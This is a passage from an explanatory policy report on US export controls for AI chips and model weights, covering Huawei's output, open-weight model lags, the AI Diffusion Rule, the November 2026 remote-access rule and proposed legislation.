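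Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by adding up the company's sources of memory. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 of this year's chips. About half a million more depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower type of memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

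In September 2026 Huawei announced a faster chip schedule, with a sevenfold improvement in performance over two generations. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still think Huawei will almost certainly not catch up by 2030. Export controls keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the machines that make the densest chips, and Nvidia is improving too. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected the gap to widen, with Nvidia's lead in performance per chip growing from about five times to seventeen times by 2027. Both forecasts rely on the two companies' statements about their future products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent sources.

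Huawei had 28 percent of China's data center AI chip market in the first half of the year and Nvidia had 34 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) names Alibaba, Cambricon and Hygon as other growing Chinese suppliers. If these other suppliers together make as much compute as Huawei, China's output is still below 8 percent of Nvidia's, even before counting the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. So the premise that the United States and its allies control most of the supply holds up well, probably until the end of the decade.

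### Whether Huawei can fill the orders that Washington refuses

Huawei has started looking for customers abroad for its AI chips, even though China is still short of them. The Carnegie Endowment article had predicted that the shortage would keep China from exporting them.

In June 2026 the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America was only considering whether to offer its Ascend AI chips there, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). By November 30 Huawei was renting out clusters of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, to overseas customers, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026). Malaysia has also considered Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project, but it had not announced a supplier as of September, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend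 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* was therefore premature in calling this the first known case of a foreign government opting for Chinese AI chips over American ones.

Huawei has also bid to send 2,008 Ascend chips to Egypt, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. If the chips are as powerful as the average Ascend chip made this year, the order would provide about as much computing power as 1,200 Nvidia H100s. The cluster used to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025, had 200,000 Nvidia chips.

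Huawei would struggle with a much larger order. The UAE's 2025 agreement with the United States envisaged 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, matching a year's supply would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 output, and China's own developers want those chips. A country that wants a frontier facility therefore has no real Chinese alternative at present.

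A government that wants a modest data center for its own records and services can turn to Huawei instead of American suppliers. The speed of running a model often depends less on how fast the chip calculates than on how fast it reads the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. On that assumption, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computation per dollar but no more memory speed per dollar. Nvidia's better software probably gives it an edge in practice, and Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand of these chips this year. Still, this is the part of the market where refusing to sell is most likely to send customers to Huawei, and the part Egan wants American companies to supply.

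### The small lead over open-weight models

A country can also get advanced AI without importing many chips by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. The best open-weight models are Chinese and not far behind the best closed American models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones on an index that combines many tests. For each open model, it identifies the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

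Open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can tune their models to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private results are probably a better guide. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score internally before they release the model.

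These figures are all smaller than the gap in compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If compute were all that mattered and the amount needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, Chinese developers would take nearly two years to match each American model. They take much less time than that, partly because it is easier to follow than to lead. Egan notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model in little more than four months, and that many people think it trained on o1's answers or picked up OpenAI's methods through informal conversations. Chinese developers also use American chips, including smuggled ones.

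Control of hardware has not given the United States a monopoly on capable models, and a policy that depends on such a monopoly will fail. Supporters of the controls have two good replies. First, nobody knows how large the lag would be without them, and DeepSeek's chief executive has named the bans on advanced chips as the company's main problem. Second, compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. A country with seven times the compute can run roughly seven times as many AI researchers or programmers, even if its rival has an equally good model.

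Three months could also be a long time if AI automates research. Aschenbrenner assumes a decade's progress in a year, and at that rate three months would bring two and a half years of progress at the usual pace. If AI develops more slowly, a three-month lead brings little more than a few months of stronger sales.

### Lost markets and rival supply chains

Critics of export controls expect them to create the foreign competitors they are meant to prevent, because customers who can't buy American chips will buy others, and their money will fund better ones. The Carnegie Endowment article cites commercial satellites as a precedent. The United States began treating them as munitions in 1999, and a European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without the controlled American parts. The article gives no market figures, and says only that American controls may have helped foreign space industries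 grow.

Europe, however, already had companies that could build a good satellite. An AI chip industry needs ASML's machines, Korean memory and TSMC's factories, and the Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments have so far largely cooperated with Washington. The article also cites Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution, which mostly cost British manufacturers foreign sales. But a skilled worker could memorize the design of a textile mill and take it abroad, as Samuel Slater did when he left England for the United States in 1789, while nobody can reproduce an advanced chip factory from memory.

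American chipmakers have lost the Chinese market, and Huawei has taken much of the business. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review from mid-2025, puts the cost of the controls to the chip industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown. It also cites former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as more or less conceding that the controls sped up China's progress. But Beijing already wanted its own chip industry, and it set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before Washington restricted AI chip sales to China. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy Chinese chips and made those chips harder to produce. Judging by current output, the second effect is larger.

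The objection is stronger outside China. Refusing a small order from Egypt or Malaysia does little to protect the American lead and gives Huawei a foreign customer it may keep for years.

### Resentment among excluded countries

Countries outside the club may also resent their exclusion. An industry source in the Carnegie Endowment article said that national limits on chips would be a "trustometer," a public measure of how far the United States trusts each country. Emirati sources said that Chinese officials had already cited the delays to the G42 project as proof of American arrogance. Excluded countries might also stop cooperating on AI safety.

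Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarizes a June 2026 workshop on what these countries want. Most don't expect to build everything themselves, but they want enough control over AI to protect their own interests, and they worry more about dependence than about catastrophic accidents. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch." Egan cites American power over international finance, including the removal of Iranian banks from the SWIFT payments network in 2012, as a model for AI, but that kind of power gives foreign customers a reason not to depend on American AI.

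One possible answer is "assured access," a promise of continued use of frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. According to the workshop memo, few governments are likely to trust such a promise from the United States at present. Assured access would work best with countries that have something to bargain with, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Supporters of control can reply that resentment matters little if countries have no alternative, and that many national AI plans lack money and expertise. But the memo also notes that "good enough" AI may meet most of a country's needs, and open-weight models already supply that. The United States has the most leverage over the few countries that want the best systems.

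### Power over everyone else

Even if control works as intended, it would give one country, or a few of its companies, enormous power over everyone else. The Cairo Review essay warns that the most advanced systems will stay secret and that other governments, including American allies, will not be kept informed. It quotes the view that such decisions are too important for "a bunch of AI programmers, tech CEOs, or government insiders," which the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered as something supporters of direct democracy might say, not necessarily as his own opinion. The Stanford memo reports a similar fear of "geopolitical subordination" in middle powers and emerging economies.

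The essay adds that trying to win such power is itself dangerous. If Beijing believes that American companies are about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack their data centers or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Washington might be tempted to strike first for the same reason. The essay proposes talks between the two governments and the inclusion of Chinese companies in safety work. It cites a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, that an AI race between the two countries could create ideal conditions for safety disasters.

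In the best-known reply, a 2024 essay quoted by The Cairo Review, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, perhaps only a temporary one, and then share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Supporters think that some country will lead regardless, and that a democracy is less likely than China to abuse the position. But countries outside the coalition would have to trust its members to share once the coalition no longer needed anyone's help. The proposal also doesn't settle who inside the leading country would control the technology.

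Spreading data centers around the world would not by itself solve this problem. Under most plans for diffusion, American companies would still supply or run the facilities, so more countries would have AI on their soil without much say over it. The Cairo Review essay recommends open weights, which would give other countries real independence. But open weights would also make it easier for new developers to join the race, the outcome supporters of control most want to avoid.

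## How US export licensing decides where AI chips can go

US administrations have mostly used export licenses to decide whether to restrict AI chips or let them spread. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who needs one for AI chips. BIS has rewritten its chip rules several times since 2022, most recently in November 2026. An American company can now send chips to its own data centers in Britain or Japan without a license, but it needs one to send them to its data centers in Abu Dhabi.

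### How officials judge a shipment

American export law covers more than goods shipped from the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many of them reach their final destination without entering the United States. BIS still claims authority over them under the foreign direct product rule, because they are made with American software and equipment. The law also covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and changes of user or use within a foreign country.

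An exporter starts by classifying the product. The main category for AI chips has the code 3A090, and servers that contain such chips have a related code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) based the category on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

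989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, slightly below the rating of Nvidia's 2020 A100. It also controls some weaker chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them. Every chip a company would want for a frontier facility is far above these limits.

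Whether an exporter needs a license also depends on the destination. BIS groups countries by its concerns about them, and an exporter needs a license to send AI chips to most members of three groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, including most of the Middle East, and D:5 covers those under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Five more countries joined the list in November. Destination alone does not trigger a license requirement for Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union except Cyprus, which is treated separately.

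The exporter also has to find out where the buyer has its headquarters. A company headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau needs a license for AI chips anywhere in the world, and so do its foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese cloud company can't avoid the controls by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Ireland. This requirement dates from November 2023, but confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule left some companies unsure whether the requirement still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS confirmed on May 31 that it did, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The headquarters test doesn't apply to companies from other countries where AI chips need a license. An Emirati company needs a license for chips in Abu Dhabi, but its headquarters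 doesn't trigger a license requirement for chips in France.

A shipment that passes both tests may still need a license because of its end use. Weapons programs are the traditional example, and since November the restricted uses have included data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. These rules depend on what the exporter knows. Export law counts awareness of a high probability of a restricted use as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who its customer's customers are.

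If the exporter needs a license, BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. In principle they have 90 days to decide or send it to the president, but time spent waiting for information or seeking assurances from a foreign government doesn't count. The rules tell officials whether to start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or neither. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved some sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the US had approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, though an approved license doesn't always lead to a sale.

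Officials can attach conditions to an approval. They may limit who can use the chips, require guards and cybersecurity measures, or ask for regular reports and inspections. These conditions give BIS some influence over a foreign site after the chips arrive, because the owner will probably want another license when it replaces the chips.

Suppose an American cloud company wants to put 10,000 H100s in a data center it owns in Malaysia. Exporting controlled chips like these to Malaysia now requires a license, but American buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports. The company can go ahead unless it plans to rent too much of the capacity to Chinese customers. A Malaysian company ordering the same chips for its own data center there would need a license. If the American company built in Finland instead, it would need no license or reports.

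### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, tried to set limits in advance for nearly the whole world. It extended the license requirement for AI chips to every country, with exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wanted to encourage "secure ecosystems" for AI in countries that raised few concerns, while keeping a check on the largest concentrations of chips. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

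The rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could import chips for use there almost freely. Macau and the countries under arms embargoes made up the bottom tier, where exporters could expect to be refused a license. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states.

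Chips could reach a middle-tier country in several ways, each with its own limit. The rule set most of these limits in TPP, which the table converts into equivalent numbers of H100s.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | Most buyers | About 1,700 H100s per buyer per year |
| Ordinary licenses | Any buyer outside the bottom tier | About 50,000 H100s per country in total from 2025 to 2027 |
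| National approval | Approved companies based outside the bottom tier | About 320,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2027 |
| Universal approval | Approved companies based in the top tier | A share of the company's own computing power |

A middle-tier government could roughly double its country's allowance for ordinary licenses by reaching a security agreement with Washington. Chips that approved companies imported for their own sites did not count toward the allowance.

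Universal approval was the route that mattered most to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It let a company that met security standards build in many countries without a separate license for each shipment. As Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains, an approved company could place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25 percent in all middle-tier countries together. American companies also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States, but approved companies from allied countries did not.

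An American company with one million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance. The remaining 250,000 could have gone to any of the 18 allies, and all of them could have gone to one country. If the company had put none in the middle tier, it could have put up to 500,000 in the allied countries. It could not have sent any to China.

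These shares tied growth abroad to growth at home. For each chip in Brazil, a company needed about 13 others elsewhere, at least seven of them in the United States. The rule measured the shares in computing power, not number of chips, so a company that put its newest chips abroad would have reached the limits with fewer of them.

The requirement to keep half at home would probably have affected few American companies at first, because about three quarters of the world's AI compute was already in the United States. The 7 percent limit was much tighter. A company that wanted 500,000 chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed more than seven million in total, and even Google had only the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025. Several companies could have shared a campus of that size, each using its own 7 percent.

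The percentage limits also favored the largest companies. Google could have put about 350,000 H100s in one middle-tier country, while a newer developer with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 there. A young company attracted by cheap foreign electricity would have had to apply for national rather than universal approval to build its first big site in the middle tier, however good its security was.

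### The objections and the end of the rule

Foreign governments disliked the ranking as much as the limits. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although the EU is supposed to be a single market. A German company could have bought chips freely for use in Munich but would have faced limits in neighboring Poland, a NATO ally. Switzerland and Israel, both long-standing customers of American technology companies, were in the same tier as countries with far weaker ties to Washington.

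American companies complained about paperwork and lost sales. Nvidia and Microsoft also warned that customers with limited access to American chips would turn to China. This warning was strongest for mid-sized orders, such as a national cloud with several thousand chips, which would have needed a license or special approval and which Huawei could plausibly have supplied. It was weaker for the largest orders, which Huawei couldn't have filled, and for small ones, which the rule exempted from licensing. Huawei's later bid in Egypt, for instance, offered less computing power than a single buyer could order each year under this exemption.

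The fixed limits were also likely to become outdated. The country allowance of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s but only about 13,000 of Nvidia's B300s, so it would have covered fewer chips with each new generation. BIS could have raised the allowance, just as it could have revised the list of allies, but every revision would have started another argument about what each country deserved.

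Supporters could reply that the rule at least gave companies predictable limits. An approved company could have planned years of construction from published percentages, without negotiating over each site. Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

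The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. It required companies to get licenses for chips going almost anywhere, but officials had orders not to enforce that requirement. Some passages also restated older controls that were still in force. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it was unclear throughout this period which parts still applied.

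### Selling the whole package

The new administration preferred to promote exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which supports sales of complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. They also name the countries they want to sell to. The government can help the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and diplomatic support.

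This is close to what supporters of diffusion had asked for. A foreign government that wants a working AI service may not want to buy chips from one company, hire another to install them and then find a model to run. Huawei can offer much of that in one contract, often with Chinese state financing. The State Department's rival bid in Egypt takes the same approach.

The program could lower an American builder's borrowing costs for a site abroad and give the builder ready access to an ambassador, but it doesn't replace an export license. The president's order requires participants to obey export controls, so a consortium could win government support for a project and still have to wait for another part of the government to approve the chips. The program is also better suited to data centers that serve foreign customers than to frontier training sites.

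### The March 2026 draft

In March 2026 the press reported on a draft plan that would have brought back worldwide licensing, with requirements based on the size of the order rather than a fixed ranking of countries. Orders of up to about 1,000 chips would have gone through a simple process, and larger orders would have received closer review. For orders above about 200,000 chips, the foreign government would have had to make security commitments, and the buyer's side would have had to invest in AI in the United States.

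The draft avoided the public ranking that had offended many governments, but replaced it with negotiations in which a country could not know in advance what it would have to offer. The investment condition would also have changed the purpose of the license, because foreign investment in American data centers helps keep most compute in the United States but does not protect exported chips from theft or misuse. The Diffusion Rule pursued the same aim by requiring American companies to keep half of their computing power at home. Under the draft, foreign buyers would have paid for some of the computing power built in the United States.

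The draft might have affected American companies even where the foreign buyer bore the cost. A cloud company building abroad for a national AI project would have had to wait for two governments to agree on investments it didn't control. According to press reports, the Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month. The rule BIS issued in November has no worldwide license requirement, no tiers based on order size and no investment condition. Washington can still bargain for investment when it considers individual licenses, as it has with the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

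### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent presidential order, but covers the same chips. It formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and adds two requirements that affect data centers abroad.

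The first is a license for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up with someone else. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Malaysia's unrecorded server exports to China are one reason for concern. Another is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month that BIS agents and local police inspected its Singapore operations. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

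Companies based in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt from the license requirement in these five countries. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption depends on monthly reports. Morrison Foerster adds that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file these reports.

This exemption makes reasonable sense given the risk of diversion, because Amazon has more to lose from a smuggling scandal than a small company set up last year, and American prosecutors can easily reach its managers. But the exemption depends only on where a company is based, not on how well it guards its chips, so a careless American cloud company can put chips in Malaysia without the license that a careful Japanese one needs.

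The exemption may also be hard to apply when several companies share a project. For example, a Malaysian firm might own the building, a second firm might own the chips, and an American tenant might use all of the chips. The companies would have to establish which of them counts as the recipient or end user to know whether they need a license. The exemption is much simpler to apply when an American company owns the chips it uses.

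BIS can also act against countries that tolerate evasion. It lists import restrictions, tighter chip controls and penalties for individual companies among the possible responses. An American company in Thailand therefore depends partly on how well Thai officials prevent evasion by others, because a new restriction on Thailand could end the exemption for the company's next shipment.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

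The second requirement closes a long-standing gap. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The user received only the results of the calculations, while the machine stayed where it was. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia if their owner had obtained them legally.

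BIS now controls AI chips according to who will use them, though it still does not treat remote access as an export in itself. A supplier needs a license to send AI chips to any foreign data center if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The buyer's nationality makes no difference, so an American cloud company in London needs the license too. BIS will decide these applications case by case.

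To convert the threshold into H100s, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is about 95 standard eight-chip servers. The number is much smaller for newer chips, as the table shows. The table also includes the old Diffusion Rule allowance for comparison.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips in 12 million TPP | Chips in the old country allowance of 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
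| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 | 22,000 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 13,000 |

Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer would pass the threshold with its third rack. The threshold, equivalent to 760 H100s, is tiny for a frontier developer, since the cluster that trained Grok 4 had about 260 times as many chips. But a capable Chinese developer can do a lot with a modest cluster. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have slower links than the H100 but the same TPP. That cluster would be 2.7 times the threshold.

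BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as one system, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by dividing a large cluster among neighboring buildings. This should stop most attempts to spread a training run across sites, but it is less likely to stop inference. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unrelated data centers and use them to answer customers' questions without any single site passing the threshold, though BIS may decide that such arrangements count as linked.

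The threshold also affects customers with no ties to China. Because BIS looks at the whole data center, one Chinese tenant with 800 H100s could mean the operator needs a license for later shipments meant for other customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, but many will probably find it simpler to turn those customers away.

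Some Chinese business can continue because the license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. EconoTimes reports that this exemption has conditions, including reports and checks on the customer. It will still be difficult to police because the same chips can train a language model.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these older sites contestable. Their owners may have bought the chips legally and rented them out while BIS's published view allowed it. Threatening to block their future chip purchases is safer for BIS than punishing them for past conduct, and the threat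 is serious because data centers replace their equipment every few years.

The control applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia. A Chinese company's American subsidiary might therefore be able to rent a large cluster in the United States. On November 12, a few days before BIS released the rule, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to address such subsidiaries, as well as smuggling and remote access abroad.

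The National Security Council and the Treasury Department, not BIS, ordered and wrote the rule, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan that this had no precedent in their experience. Companies that used to lobby one office about chip rules may now have to persuade several. They can send comments to BIS until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider commenting on the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites.

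### Who carries the burden

The licensing rules now favor American companies over most of their foreign competitors. The table shows who needs a license for AI chips, assuming the data center provides no more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

| Location of the data center | American company | Company from Britain, Japan or India | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Finland, Japan | No license | No license | License |
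| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No license, but reports | License | License |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE | License | License | License |
| China | License | License | License |

American and allied companies compete on equal terms in allied countries, and the Gulf is difficult for everyone. But in the five newly licensed countries, an American hyperscaler can promise a customer a delivery date while its Japanese or Malaysian competitor is still waiting for a licensing decision. This advantage is valuable because Singapore and Malaysia have some of Asia's largest data center markets. It may also lead some local firms to lease data center space to American companies instead of running their own AI clouds.

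Foreign chip designers also face new obstacles. Manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country to which exports require a license. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through front companies, but a legitimate start-up in Singapore will have to meet the same requirements.

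Most of the burden on American builders is compliance work. They have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, monitor how that customer uses the chips, and prepare for a change in ownership that could suddenly make a permitted customer a restricted one. Large cloud companies already have departments for this, while smaller American companies get the same exemption but have fewer lawyers to help them keep it.

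Customers may also see a different risk in American suppliers. A Brazilian bank that rents from an American cloud doesn't need a license, but Brazil now depends on an exemption that the US government gave to American companies and can withdraw. The Chinese government called the new controls "economic coercion," according to an Associated Press report cited by EconoTimes. Chinese officials would probably have objected to any controls, but the Brazilian and Malaysian governments may find the complaint persuasive.

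### Congress and the threatened tax

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed stricter chip laws, mostly because they distrust the executive branch's decisions about China. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026. It would give BIS explicit power to control remote access to chips, including by companies that never ship anything. The November rule controls some remote access without a new law, but BIS had to tie that control to chips being moved or put to a different use. The bill would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating data centers that are already running.

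The Chip Security Act would matter more to ordinary American builders. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, for instance by measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server. The requirement would apply even to chips a company keeps in its own guarded building in Norway. Supporters hope it would reveal smuggling without constant inspections and might eventually justify looser licensing for honest buyers. Chipmakers worry that customers will see the feature as a way for Washington to track or disable their machines.

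Two other proposals concern sales to China and similar countries. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers first, but Congress left it out of the annual defense law in December 2025. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block large chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. Both would probably leave more chips for American companies, including those that build abroad. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

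On November 20, the day after the new rule took effect, Trump suggested a much broader barrier, saying that American companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax." *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no rate or date and had not yet discussed the idea with officials. Trump argued that China would otherwise "take all of them," and said his administration would block a planned data center in Finland.

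Such a tax would conflict with much of the government's existing policy. The American AI Exports Program offers companies public money to build AI systems abroad, and the November rule gives them an advantage over foreign competitors in five countries. A new tax would also ordinarily need an act of Congress. But companies can't dismiss the threat entirely, because a large data center takes years to pay for itself and its owners will need government goodwill throughout. Finland was one of the 18 favored allies under the Diffusion Rule, and an American company still needs no license to send its chips there.

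## Government control over who may use and host frontier models

An American company that ships its chips to a data center in Finland can't put them to use until it sends a model there too. To serve customers from the site, it has to copy the model's weights onto the Finnish machines. To train a new model there, it has to send its code and data and let engineers, probably including some Finns, work on the unfinished weights. American export law can apply to each of these steps, whatever it requires for the chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to bar all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone, including Americans.

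### When using a model counts as an export

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. A company that emails the design of a jet engine to a factory in Brazil has exported it, even though nothing went through customs. Showing the design to a Brazilian engineer in Ohio can also be an export, which the regulations call a "deemed export." When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats it as sent to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules, so a French engineer with a green card can sometimes see technology that a French colleague on a temporary visa cannot.

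Model weights fit this system fairly well because they are a file that someone can copy and carry away. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a company that gives a foreigner access to the weights themselves probably does release technology. That is much harder to say of a company that only answers a customer's typed questions, because the customer never sees the weights or the source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release of technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

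The government's best counterargument is that users can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. The comparison works for ordinary customers, who ask far too few questions to copy a model. It is weaker for a company that sends millions of questions, but a limit on bulk use would address that better than a ban based on citizenship.

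### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list for the first time in January 2025, in a category with the code 4E091. The category covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and gets 40 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. It would reach the threshold in about a month:

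10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. Companies from the United States and its 18 favored allies could generally keep controlled weights in any of those countries without a license, but needed one for most other places. The rule also applied to some weights that companies trained abroad on American-designed chips.

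This control restricted where copies of a model could be kept. Foreigners could still use the model remotely, for example by sending questions from India to a data center in Virginia. But for a company building abroad, the control could have been as important as the chip limits, because a developer with permission to put 50,000 chips in India would still have needed permission to load its best model onto them.

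The category stayed in the regulations, unenforced like the rest of the Diffusion Rule, until the new chip rule deleted it on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. So in June 2026 the Commerce Department still had a written control on model weights, but the administration had publicly disavowed it. When officials decided to restrict a particular model, they did so by private letter.

### The order of June 12

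Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

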